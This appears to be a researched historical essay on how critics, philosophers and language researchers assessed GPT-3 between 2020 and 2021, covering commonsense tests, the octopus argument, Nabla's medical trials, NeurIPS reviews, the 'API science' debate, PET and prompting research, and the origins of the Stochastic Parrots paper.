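Davis had already tested GPT-3 in August 2020 with Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had asked OpenAI for access but not received it. Marcus had criticised GPT-2 earlier that year for lacking a stable picture of the world, and they wanted to know whether the much larger GPT-3 had the same problem. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access, ran their prompts. They published their conclusions on 22 August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

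Most of the prompts were short stories that stopped just before the reader would need some everyday knowledge. In one, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a defence lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but that his expensive French bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 had him wear it to court, where a bailiff escorted him to the courtroom.

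In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 results from about 80 prompts. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7.

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 | 45% |
| Failure | 70 | 45% |
| Flawed | 16 | 10% |

Marcus and Davis called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer. A 45% success rate on the remaining prompts is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary questions.

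All six examples in the magazine article were failures, but two look less damning in the full list, which also gives GPT-3's answers at another setting. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 had "you" saw the door in half with a table saw at one setting and take the table apart at the other. When someone stirred lemonade with a cigarette, its answer turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America at one setting, and at the other the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis marked both alternative answers as successes. People who posted GPT-3 demonstrations that summer had also selected their examples, favouring successes, but few of them published everything they had tried.

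The grape juice result is stronger evidence than a single silly answer, because Marcus and Davis varied the ingredient. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker went to hospital after bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after grape juice. A writer might use an absentminded mistake, a drink the character can't smell and a great thirst to set up a poisoning, and GPT-3 continued the story that way with every ingredient. This fits Marcus and Davis's explanation that the model had learned how words go together without learning about the things they describe.

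### What a wrong answer proves

In his post on nonsense questions too, Sabeti argued that a failure shows only that one prompt did not work.

Marcus and Davis had already answered this objection in their MIT Technology Review article. They reworded the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question, with an introduction explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. But they argued that a user cannot know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. Rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right only works for someone who already knows that grape juice is harmless.

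Sabeti was right about whether the model has an ability at all, and Marcus and Davis were right about whether anyone can depend on it. But Marcus and Davis's headline conclusion, that GPT-3 had "no idea what it's talking about", is a claim about ability, and their evidence supports it less well than it supports their warning not to trust the model.

The defence also becomes too easy if a critic must accept any successful rewording. The reworded grape juice question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Over five independent wordings, guessing would give at least one correct answer 97% of the time. A fairer test would choose the wording first and then use it on new questions. Sabeti came closer to this than most people that summer, although he changed his prompt after seeing a mistake.

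A few retests used prompts that did not hint at the answers. For the LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, the writer told GPT-3 that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 then handled all the examples from Marcus's earlier critique of GPT-2, such as how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each. The writer concluded that Marcus was wrong, and that GPT-3 had some common sense and reasoning ability, though less than an adult. The introduction contained no arithmetic, so it could only have indicated what kind of answer to write.

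Poor test design weakened other sceptical work. In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and dismissed the idea that it was the start of general AI as "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their paper, objected that all three tests had significant flaws. The mathematics test, for example, targeted calculation, a known weakness of GPT-3. A model can calculate badly and still have other general abilities, so this failure could not support such a broad conclusion.

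### The octopus under the sea

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made an argument that did not depend on any particular prompt. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, won an award at the main computational linguistics conference in July 2020. They wrote it with earlier models in mind, but many people applied its argument to GPT-3. Bender later helped write the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

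Bender and Koller distinguished form from meaning. Form is the language itself, such as the letters on a page. Meaning connects form to something outside language, including what the speaker wants to achieve. If someone asks you to open the window, you can understand the request because you know about windows and can guess that the person is hot. A language model receives only the words. They concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

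In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it has never seen anything they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It can probably manage small talk. But then the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what her friend thinks of it, or writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with two sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not give useful advice, because it could not connect the words to coconuts, sticks or bears.

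They also ran similar prompts on GPT-2, which gave incoherent advice about the bear and got simple arithmetic wrong. They wrote that such arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3 contradicted this within weeks of its release by getting every two-digit addition right when its prompt included examples. Branwen also ran several of their prompts on GPT-3 and got correct arithmetic and, with some coaxing, sensible advice about bears.

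Julian Michael, the doctoral student who later recalled finding large models' benchmark wins uninteresting, replied to both sides in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He argued that Branwen's results did not address Bender and Koller's point. They had used the bear to illustrate an ability the octopus lacks. The woman's real friend could think up a plan for a situation new to them both, and a model that recalled the National Park Service's advice on bears would not have shown this ability. Branwen had also needed a carefully built prompt, which a woman running from a bear would not have time to write.

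But Michael did not think GPT-2's failures proved much either. The octopus learns to imitate one person and is then tested on imitating that person, whereas Bender and Koller tested a model trained to imitate web text on whether its answers were true and helpful. Michael called this "out-of-task". His example was BERT, whose top two completions for "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird". These errors need not show ignorance, because people rarely write down obvious facts, and "pigs fly" may be more common in print than "pigs walk". A model could know what is true and still be right to predict something false. Michael wrote that even a program that had reproduced a human atom for atom would fail by this standard.

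Michael also noted that the argument predicts little about behaviour, only that a model trained on form will eventually fail some test. No success can refute that prediction, because the model might still fail a harder test. He nevertheless thought the argument was useful to researchers, because it leads them to ask why the woman's friend can help her, and so to consider what knowledge text might leave out.

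Sceptics could therefore explain away successes as easily as enthusiasts explained away failures. Michael recalled a 2015 discussion of the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of pronoun puzzles designed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." Systems later scored over 90%, and other researchers found shortcuts in the puzzles, so she was partly right. But someone who gives that answer to every new result cannot learn from any of them. Michael preferred to ask which abilities a model could get from text alone.

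### Nine philosophers

In July 2020, the philosophy website Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays by nine philosophers, edited by Annette Zimmermann. Raphaël Millière had GPT-3 write replies to these essays.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, was among the most impressed. He acknowledged that GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but called it "instantly one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced". He found it disconcerting that GPT-3 could write a plausible interview with him. Chalmers described its training as mindless because it only analysed the statistics of language, but he thought that doing this very well required some general intelligence and that GPT-3 showed glimmers of it. His argument is close to Branwen's about prediction, but more cautious.

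Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thought GPT-3 was incapable of understanding. She described understanding as continuous work in which a person connects new experiences and beliefs to old ones and repairs the connections that break. On this view, no single clever answer can demonstrate understanding, so the interview that unsettled Chalmers was weak evidence of it. GPT-3 was particularly weak by this standard because its parameters stayed fixed after training and it kept nothing from one prompt to the next.

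Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, took a position between these two. Rini thought GPT-3 was more than just a machine, because it was a statistical summary of what millions of people had written, but did not consider it a mind.

The philosophers mostly agreed about what GPT-3 did but disagreed about what understanding requires, so more test questions could have settled little between Chalmers and Vallor unless they had first agreed on what would count as evidence of understanding.

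### Medicine and LeCun's aeroplanes

In October, the French health technology company Nabla tested whether GPT-3 was good enough for medicine. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire (2020) tried the model on tasks ranging from booking appointments to diagnosis. OpenAI's guidelines already described healthcare as high-stakes and did not support using the model for diagnosis.

| Task | What happened |
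|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Offered 7 pm to a patient who had said 6 pm was the limit |
| Checking insurance | Found the 10-dollar charge for an X-ray in a four-page table, but could not add up the charges for several examinations |
| Mental health support | Told a simulated patient who asked about suicide to go ahead |
| Diagnosis of a young girl | Ignored her fever, which pointed to a sinus infection, and mentioned a rash she did not have |
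| Another diagnosis | Missed a blood clot in the lung |

The suicide answer became the best-known result. Nabla compared GPT-3 with Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist with fixed rules. Eliza was much simpler, but its designer could know everything it might say. Nabla also worried that a tired emergency doctor could mistake a well-written sentence for a medically correct one.

These were individual examples, and Nabla gave no success rates, so they don't show how often GPT-3 made such mistakes. Even a few examples were informative for medicine, though, because a system that sometimes encourages suicide is unsafe for patients, however well it does the rest of the time. The objection that another prompt might have worked is also weaker here, because patients choose their own words.

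On 27 October, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, used Nabla's results to argue against scaling up language models. He wrote in a Facebook post, quoted by Futurism, that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models. According to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020), LeCun said that GPT-3 was entertaining and perhaps mildly useful for creative work, but that other approaches were better at answering questions and holding conversations. He compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon by building aeroplanes that fly ever higher, which might break altitude records, but "going to the moon will require a completely different approach."

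LeCun had ties to the Nabla study. Two of his former colleagues at Facebook had helped found the company, and the study's authors thanked him for reading drafts. He also asserted his comparison more than he argued for it. An aeroplane cannot reach the moon because its wings and engines need air, and engineers can say exactly where they stop working. LeCun did not identify a similar barrier for language models, and a few bad medical answers from one model could not reveal one.

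In May 2024, LeCun was still saying that large language models could not reason "in any reasonable definition of the term" or plan hierarchically, as Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* reported from an interview with the Financial Times. He turned out to be wrong about reasoning, though later models did not learn it through text prediction alone.

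Nabla changed course sooner. In March 2023 it launched a tool based on GPT-3 that wrote up consultations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital health startup launches GPT-based Chrome extension to help clinicians with paperwork*, and 20 clinics in the United States and France used the early version. This was not quite a reversal, because the 2020 study had predicted that language models would improve quickly and had named consultation summaries as one likely use. The new tool also did paperwork for clinicians rather than diagnosing patients.

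### What became of the failed examples

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had been undecided about GPT-3 two years before, went back to Marcus's examples. In *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial, and a larger model soon succeeds at it. The then-current version of GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marked them. Alexander also tried the six failures from the 2020 magazine article and gave the new version 4.5 out of 6.

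Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran their whole collection a few days later with a version called text-davinci-002. These are the results for the six examples:

| Example | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Right | Flawed |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Right | Right |
| Bathing suit in court | Half right | Wrong |
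| Choosing a present for Jack | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Right | Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Right | Right |

The newer version succeeded 50% of the time on the full set of 80 prompts, compared with 45% in 2020. A five-point difference between samples this small could easily be chance. Davis and Marcus acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer and mistakes subtler, an improvement that their strict marking mostly did not capture. Some answers had also got worse. When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, the 2020 version correctly counted seven, and the 2022 version counted five.

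They objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvements but not declines. The 2020 results support this objection. The older GPT-3 had already got the table and lemonade examples right at the other temperature setting, so two of Alexander's four clear successes might have appeared even if the model had not improved.

It was also unclear whether size contributed to the improvement since 2020. Alexander described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but OpenAI had also changed its training. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, pointed out that about 40 contractors had labelled examples for fine-tuning, and suggested that they were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand. The OpenAI description quoted in the post says only that the contractors labelled data for further training. Alexander had checked for memorised answers by trying similar questions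 in different words, and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples. Even so, only the step from GPT-2 to the original GPT-3 is a fairly clean test of scaling.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer had risen since GPT-2, but saw "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. The bet was safe because, as Michael had argued about the octopus, a model can improve enormously and still fail some test.

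Alexander had never said that the improvements proved Marcus wrong. In a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he wrote that GPT had not yet shown whether statistical AI could do everything the brain does. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never called the failures proof. By then they disagreed less about the evidence than about whether the pattern of the previous three years would continue.

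In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what training to predict text could achieve. He still did not think this was a path to unlimited intelligence, arguing that people use language mainly to express and recognise intentions.

By 2026, leading models routinely handled everyday puzzles like these, and evaluators looked for their limits in long professional tasks instead. The original prompts are now of little use as tests because they have been on the web for six years, along with their authors' explanations of the right answers. Alexander's expectation about these particular mistakes was correct. Bender and Koller's argument is harder to judge from the same record, because newer models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so their success does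 not show what a model can learn from text alone.

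## How language researchers judged GPT-3

Researchers judged GPT-3 through peer review, a conference prize and their choices of what to study next. OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Four anonymous reviewers assessed it in the summer of 2020, and the conference later published their reviews.

### The peer reviews

None of the four reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues argued against accepting it, but they disagreed about what it had contributed.

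| Reviewer | Main judgement | Main criticism | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "seminal" paper that should win the best paper award | Nothing serious | Yes |
| 2 | Impressive results from a method GPT-2 had already used | Long texts leave room for few examples in the prompt | Yes |
| 3 | Either surprising reasoning or weak tests | Only a few large laboratories could repeat the work | No |
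| 4 | Useful measurements and a huge engineering effort | Few scientific insights beyond size | Yes |

Reviewer 1 called the paper one of the most interesting of the deep learning era and offered to fight for it. This reviewer was most impressed that a very large network could do a language task without fine-tuning, and described this as unforeseen. Reviewer 2, however, pointed out that the method was not new.

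Reviewer 3 did not decide whether GPT-3's high scores meant that large transformers had learned to reason just by "crunching data" or that researchers needed better tests. Either way, the reviewer expected the paper to prompt a lot of work on harder benchmarks or on cheaper ways to get the same results. The reviewer also wanted OpenAI to use the main text, not just the appendix, to describe the bug that had left test questions in the training data.

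Reviewer 4 found the better scores unsurprising, since GPT-3 had used more data, parameters and computation than the systems it was compared with. But it was not obvious beforehand that making models larger would keep helping, and Bisk and others had doubted it. The reviewer also asked which abilities better text prediction would bring, whether scores would keep rising with a thousand times more parameters, and whether they stopped improving after about 100 examples. These were good questions, and the paper answered few of them. The reviewer also complained that the media were treating GPT-3 as general artificial intelligence.

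### The best paper award

In December the paper won one of the conference's three best paper awards. According to NeurIPS (2020), members of the award committee first read the 30 submissions with the highest review scores and picked nine, which the whole committee then read and ranked. The four reviewers of the GPT-3 paper, including those who criticised it, must therefore have scored it very highly.

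The committee called it "a very surprising result" that a language model could do so well on many tasks without additional training. It expected the paper to have a substantial impact and to remain important over time. It also praised the paper's long discussion of the model's possible effects on society as an example to other researchers. Reproducibility was one of its criteria, but the committee did not mention Reviewer 3's objection in its published reasons.

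The award is strong evidence against a consensus of disappointment, at least by the end of the year. It is weaker evidence of what language researchers thought, because NeurIPS covers all of machine learning and the committee decided after a summer of public demonstrations of GPT-3.

The other two winning papers were theoretical work by university researchers, one about games and the other about choosing representative columns from a matrix. GPT-3 had needed millions of dollars of computing. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis about how AI researchers share their work, quotes a researcher who called the GPT-3 paper incredible but complained that "no academic lab could have won that award for that work". Another researcher joked that they were giddy with anticipation for a GPT-4 with 400 billion parameters, because that kind of progress was the reason to go into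 AI research.

### What researchers remembered

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 language researchers for an oral history that includes vivid accounts of how GPT-3 affected them. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had early access and tried GPT-3 on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and described the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Many of the field's classic tasks seemed finished to him. GPT-3's benchmark scores do not support that view, since fine-tuned systems still beat it on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 needed only a prompt, so his shock may have been more about the labour it saved than its accuracy.

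Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick that had only memorised things, by asking it logic questions he expected it to fail. After several attempts, he had to tell the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". His testimony is somewhat convincing because he was trying to get the opposite result, although the history does not include his questions or GPT-3's answers.

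Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI and is now at Stanford, recalled that by her estimate about two thirds of the everyday knowledge GPT-3 produced was good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless. Her figure is higher than Marcus and Davis's success rate, but they had chosen prompts to make the model fail, while she was describing its general output. She found the progress exciting but still considered GPT-3 broken.

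Researchers could be impressed by GPT-3 without believing in scaling. Liam Dugan, then at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that using it felt like having a secret, and that everyone he showed it to was amazed. But when he read a 2022 survey of the field's opinions, he thought the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence were crazy. He said he brushed them off at the time, before ChatGPT came out.

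All these accounts are memories that Quanta published in April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. By then large language models had taken over the field, which could make an early encounter with one seem more momentous than it did at the time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) also describes an existential crisis among language researchers, but attributes it to ChatGPT and similar systems. Callison-Burch did distinguish between the two events, saying he was prepared for ChatGPT because he had already gone through the same thing with GPT-3. That makes his account more credible, but also suggests that many of his colleagues had not had the same experience in 2020.

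Similar problems affect the 26 interviews in Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. They took place between November 2022 and May 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the researchers worked in North America, and all had published at least three papers, so the study left out most beginners and people who had quit the field early.

One language researcher said that text classification, the sorting of texts into categories, was solved in 2020. Researchers disagreed about whether scaling was interesting research. Some described it as an easy and reliable recipe in which more resources bring better results. A minority thought that recent models were different because new abilities had emerged with size, and some said that outsiders underestimated the engineering involved. Few valued scaling highly as a research contribution, so a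 researcher could accept that larger models worked better without wanting to spend a career building them.

Shevlane's interviews are better evidence of what people thought before ChatGPT, because he finished his thesis in 2022, before its release. A language researcher he calls Frankie told him that training at enormous scale produced "something qualitatively different", and that this was "pretty broadly recognised". Frankie thought GPT-3 had made one very large class of academic papers pointless. In these papers, researchers design a special network to suit the patterns of one task, which is unnecessary if a huge model learns the same patterns from general text. Frankie and Callison-Burch agree about what GPT-3 threatened, but one interviewee's statement doesn't establish how many researchers held this view.

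### The dispute over "API science"

Researchers were used to downloading a model such as BERT, inspecting it and changing it, but they could use GPT-3 only through the API. Julian Michael recalled in Quanta Magazine that some researchers spoke of "API science", meaning experiments on a commercial product that other people could not properly reproduce. Others answered that they had to work on the most advanced models, and that those models were available only in this way.

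Sam Bowman remembered that for a while researchers frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private system that people had to pay to use and it came from outside their community. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist now at the IT University of Copenhagen, had been thinking of making another benchmark but stopped seeing the point. She thought that testing whether GPT-3 could continue some piece of text would tell her something about GPT-3 but wasn't machine learning research, and she called it "product testing for free".

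Her objection is strongest for studies that only record what one product can do. GPT-3 was also the largest example of a common type of model, so a result about it might apply to others. To find out, a researcher would need to know what had caused the result, and the API hid much of the necessary information. Shevlane identified five limits:

| What outside researchers lacked | What this prevented |
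|---|---|
| The parameters and the network's internal activity | Tracing how GPT-3 arrived at an answer |
| A way to alter chosen parameters | Testing what a particular part of the network does |
| The training text | Checking whether GPT-3 had already seen a supposedly new task |
| Copies saved during training | Finding out when an ability appeared |
| Unlimited use | Running large experiments freely |

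The missing training text mattered especially for few-shot learning, because nobody outside OpenAI could search it to check whether a task was new to the model. The limits on use also affected what people tried. Frankie described a student who had to work out each month which experiments she could run on the largest model within her quota.

OpenAI gave academics free access. About four months after the API opened, an employee told Shevlane that more than 15 universities were using it. One group's experiments were so large that it briefly became the API's third-biggest user. By November 2021, researchers in supported countries no longer needed approval.

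Shevlane thought the API was better for research than its critics allowed. Academics used it to measure GPT-3's mathematical ability, its truthfulness and its bias against Muslims, none of which required looking inside the model. Another interviewee argued that researchers who did want to look inside could still learn plenty from smaller models. OpenAI's staff had tried to get GPT-3 to write computer code, but outside users wrote better prompts and got much better code. Shevlane favoured APIs partly because they let a company stop misuse, and he joined DeepMind in April 2022, so he was not a neutral judge either. But he also listed what the API prevented researchers from doing, and his examples show that outsiders could learn a good deal through it.

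Reproducibility was a harder problem. Reviewer 3 had meant that hardly anyone could afford to train another GPT-3. The API at least let people repeat an experiment on the existing one, but only for as long as OpenAI kept offering the same model. In March 2023 the company abruptly announced that it was withdrawing Codex, its code-writing model, which researchers had used in experiments. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that software companies usually give months or even years of notice.

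A participant in Gururaja and colleagues' study compared these models to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Physicists have only one, and they all depend on a few organisations' decisions about it. Gururaja and colleagues noted that the collider, unlike most large language models, is a public project. Most of their participants doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically valid.

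Rogers returned to the subject in April 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model and its developers had disclosed even less. Willison (2023), in *3rd April 2023*, quoted her proposed rule that reviewers should not require comparison with a model that is "not open and reasonably reproducible". Researchers could still study closed models under this rule, but reviewers could not reject a paper for not testing one.

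### A much smaller model on SuperGLUE

Schick and Schütze (2020) responded to GPT-3 by trying to match it with a model that anyone could run. *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, their September 2020 paper from LMU Munich, used a version of ALBERT with 223 million parameters, 785 times fewer than GPT-3. They could not get access to the GPT-3 API, so they compared their results with OpenAI's published SuperGLUE scores.

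Their method, pattern-exploiting training or PET, turns each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. To decide whether a restaurant review is positive, for example, PET adds "It was ___" to the end of the review. If the model prefers "great" for the blank, the answer is positive, and if it prefers "terrible", the answer is negative. ALBERT had learned to fill in blanks during pre-training, so this wording lets it use what it already knows. For most of the tasks, the method then has three steps:

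1. The researchers write several such patterns and fine-tune three copies of the model on each, using the same 32 labelled examples.
2. The fine-tuned copies together label up to 20,000 examples that have no labels.
3. A final copy trains on those labels and does the task by itself.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations, with each generation training on more examples than the last.

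| System | Parameters | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with 32 examples per task | 175 billion | 71.8 |
| PET, with 32 labelled examples per task | 223 million | 74.0 |
| iPET, with 32 labelled examples per task | 223 million | 75.4 |
| Best system trained on all the labelled data | 11 billion | 89.3 |

PET scored higher than GPT-3 on five of the eight tasks and lower on three. About 70% of iPET's lead came from one task, CB, in which a system judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. Neither PET nor GPT-3 did better than guessing on WiC, the task about word meanings.

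PET's scores also depended on the choice of training examples. With three random sets of 32 examples, PET averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 across three of the tasks, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. The gap between PET's best and worst sets is larger than its overall lead over GPT-3, so the results show that PET could match GPT-3 on this benchmark but not that it was reliably better.

On the development sets, the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 averaged 56.2 and the full model averaged 73.2. PET averaged 74.1 using ALBERT, which is somewhat smaller than the 350-million version. Changing the method and the kind of model gained about as much as making GPT-3 500 times larger. Part of the gain came from ALBERT, which, like BERT, can read a sentence in both directions. When Schick and Schütze used GPT-2 instead, the average on three tasks fell by about 20 points. They had picked ALBERT because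 it was the best model of its kind on SuperGLUE when trained on all the data, so their choice relied on more information than 32 examples provide.

PET had other limits. Someone had to write the patterns by hand and fine-tune models separately for each task. PET needed unlabelled examples to produce a single small model, although the group of fine-tuned copies worked about as well without them. It also only chose among possible answers, and Schick and Schütze left text generation to future work. A single GPT-3 model could also translate and write news articles. PET therefore weakened the case for using GPT-3 on SuperGLUE much more than the case for using it as a general system. Researchers could also apply better methods to larger models, so PET did not show that scaling was useless.

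Reviewer 3 had predicted this kind of work. NAACL's *Best Paper Awards* (2021) lists the paper as an outstanding long paper at that year's North American computational linguistics conference, which received 1,797 submissions.

### The rise of prompting

The same conference gave both of its short-paper awards to research on prompts. *Learning How to Ask* was about soft prompts, which consist of adjustable numbers instead of words. *How many data points is a prompt worth?* compared the benefit of a prompt with that of extra labelled examples. These researchers often combined prompts with fine-tuning.

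In July 2021 the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* described prompt-based learning as a new paradigm in language processing. Systems usually learn to predict a label directly from an input. In prompt-based learning, a template turns the input into a text with a gap, the language model fills the gap, and the researcher converts the model's words into an answer. This description covers PET as well as GPT-3, so researchers could use the approach without a huge model. The approach existed before GPT-3, but GPT-3 gave people a much stronger reason to take it seriously.

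Researchers soon questioned whether GPT-3's few-shot learning really used only a few examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that OpenAI had tried prompts with different wordings and numbers of examples, and had chosen the best by testing them on many more labelled questions than the prompts contained. They argued that this should not count as few-shot learning, because anyone with that many labelled questions could train a model on them instead.

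They tested what happens when a user has only five examples. The task was to recall facts, such as where Dante was born, and they had about 12 prompts to choose from for each of 41 kinds of fact. In one method, they hid one of the five examples, measured how well the model predicted it from the other four using each prompt, and repeated this for every example. Across nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, the prompts chosen by this method scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones. With the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

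These results were systematic evidence for Marcus and Davis's warning about prompt wording. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated few-shot ability. The criticism also applied to GPT-3's small rivals. ADAPET, a successor to PET, performed 2 to 10% worse when researchers had to choose its settings using only the few available examples. But the best prompts did work, so the study is better evidence of how hard it was to get good answers from GPT-3 than of whether the model could give them.

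The study also illustrates both sides of the argument about doing research through an API. Perez and colleagues used the API to test a claim about GPT-3 without OpenAI's help. But OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the four models it offered, so they had to assume these were the four largest from the GPT-3 paper. Any conclusion about how GPT-3's results changed with size depended on that assumption.

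Several of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed called prompting a paradigm shift, but most thought that the prompt-writing research of 2022 and 2023 was displacing something more fundamental. One called this research "pseudoscience" and said that people were "just poking at the model". BERT also remained central after GPT-3 appeared. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, cited it. Not all of them used BERT, but researchers could still download it and examine how it worked.

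## The dispute over the costs and harms of larger models, October 2020 to August 2021

In the autumn of 2020, some researchers began to ask whether companies should be building models as large as GPT-3. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper made the best-known case against doing so. Timnit Gebru, one of its co-authors, lost her job at Google over the paper before it was published.

### The October workshop

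On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. They came from fields including linguistics, philosophy, political science and computer science, and agreed not to attribute remarks to individuals. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised the discussion the following February. Two of its four writers then worked at OpenAI, so it is partly the company's account.

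Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more training text. One said that the steady improvement with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue in much larger models. Participants largely agreed that future models would also learn from images and other kinds of data. They also agreed that organisations at the frontier should set norms for the rest of the field.

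They disagreed about much else:

| Subject | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A model that fails on rare but important inputs does not understand | Understanding comes in degrees, and a system can do many tasks without much of it |
| Cause and effect | Language models will always exploit accidental patterns in text | With enough text, a model could learn about causes from natural experiments, as economists do |
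| Disinformation | Human writers may still be cheaper, and society has coped with similar fears about Photoshop | Automated text will cost much less than training and paying people |
| Harmful bias | Developers can reduce it with filters, fine-tuning or human feedback | Companies like OpenAI should not decide for society what counts as harmful |

One participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system where asking whether it was artificial general intelligence was not a dumb question.

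Some participants thought that developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. The summary does not give a starting date for this estimate. OpenAI's lead would have ended between late November 2020 and late February 2021 if they were counting from the GPT-3 paper in May, or between April and July 2021 if they were counting from the workshop. These participants wanted norms quickly because they expected other organisations to build such models soon.

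The summary mentions no proposal to stop building larger models. One of its closing questions is how universities could get enough funding for the computing power needed to train them.

### How the "Stochastic Parrots" paper began

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In September 2020 she wrote to Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus argument, to ask about research on the possible downsides of ever larger language models. Bender later told Quanta Magazine that Gebru saw people around her at Google constantly pushing: "OpenAI's is bigger. We've got to make ours bigger."

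Bender's account is second-hand and dates from more than four years later. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives it some support, reporting that in September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models without inviting anyone from their team. That summer, Gwern Branwen had thought that Google did not believe in scaling. If Bender's account is right, at least some Google employees already did, although they may not have controlled the budget.

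Bender and Gebru decided to write the paper together. It appeared in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In her slides for a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), Bender credits Mitchell and three other collaborators whose names are not on the published paper.

### Energy, money and training text

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues used earlier findings to argue that researchers should weigh the costs of a larger model before building it. They presented no new experiments.

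"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money that large models require. It cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others, which estimated that training a transformer with neural architecture search, an automated search for a better network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The study also estimated that raising a translation system's score by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, cost about 150,000 dollars in computing.

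Bender and colleagues argued that the people harmed by these environmental effects were rarely the ones who benefited. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models, when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High costs also kept poorer researchers out of the field.

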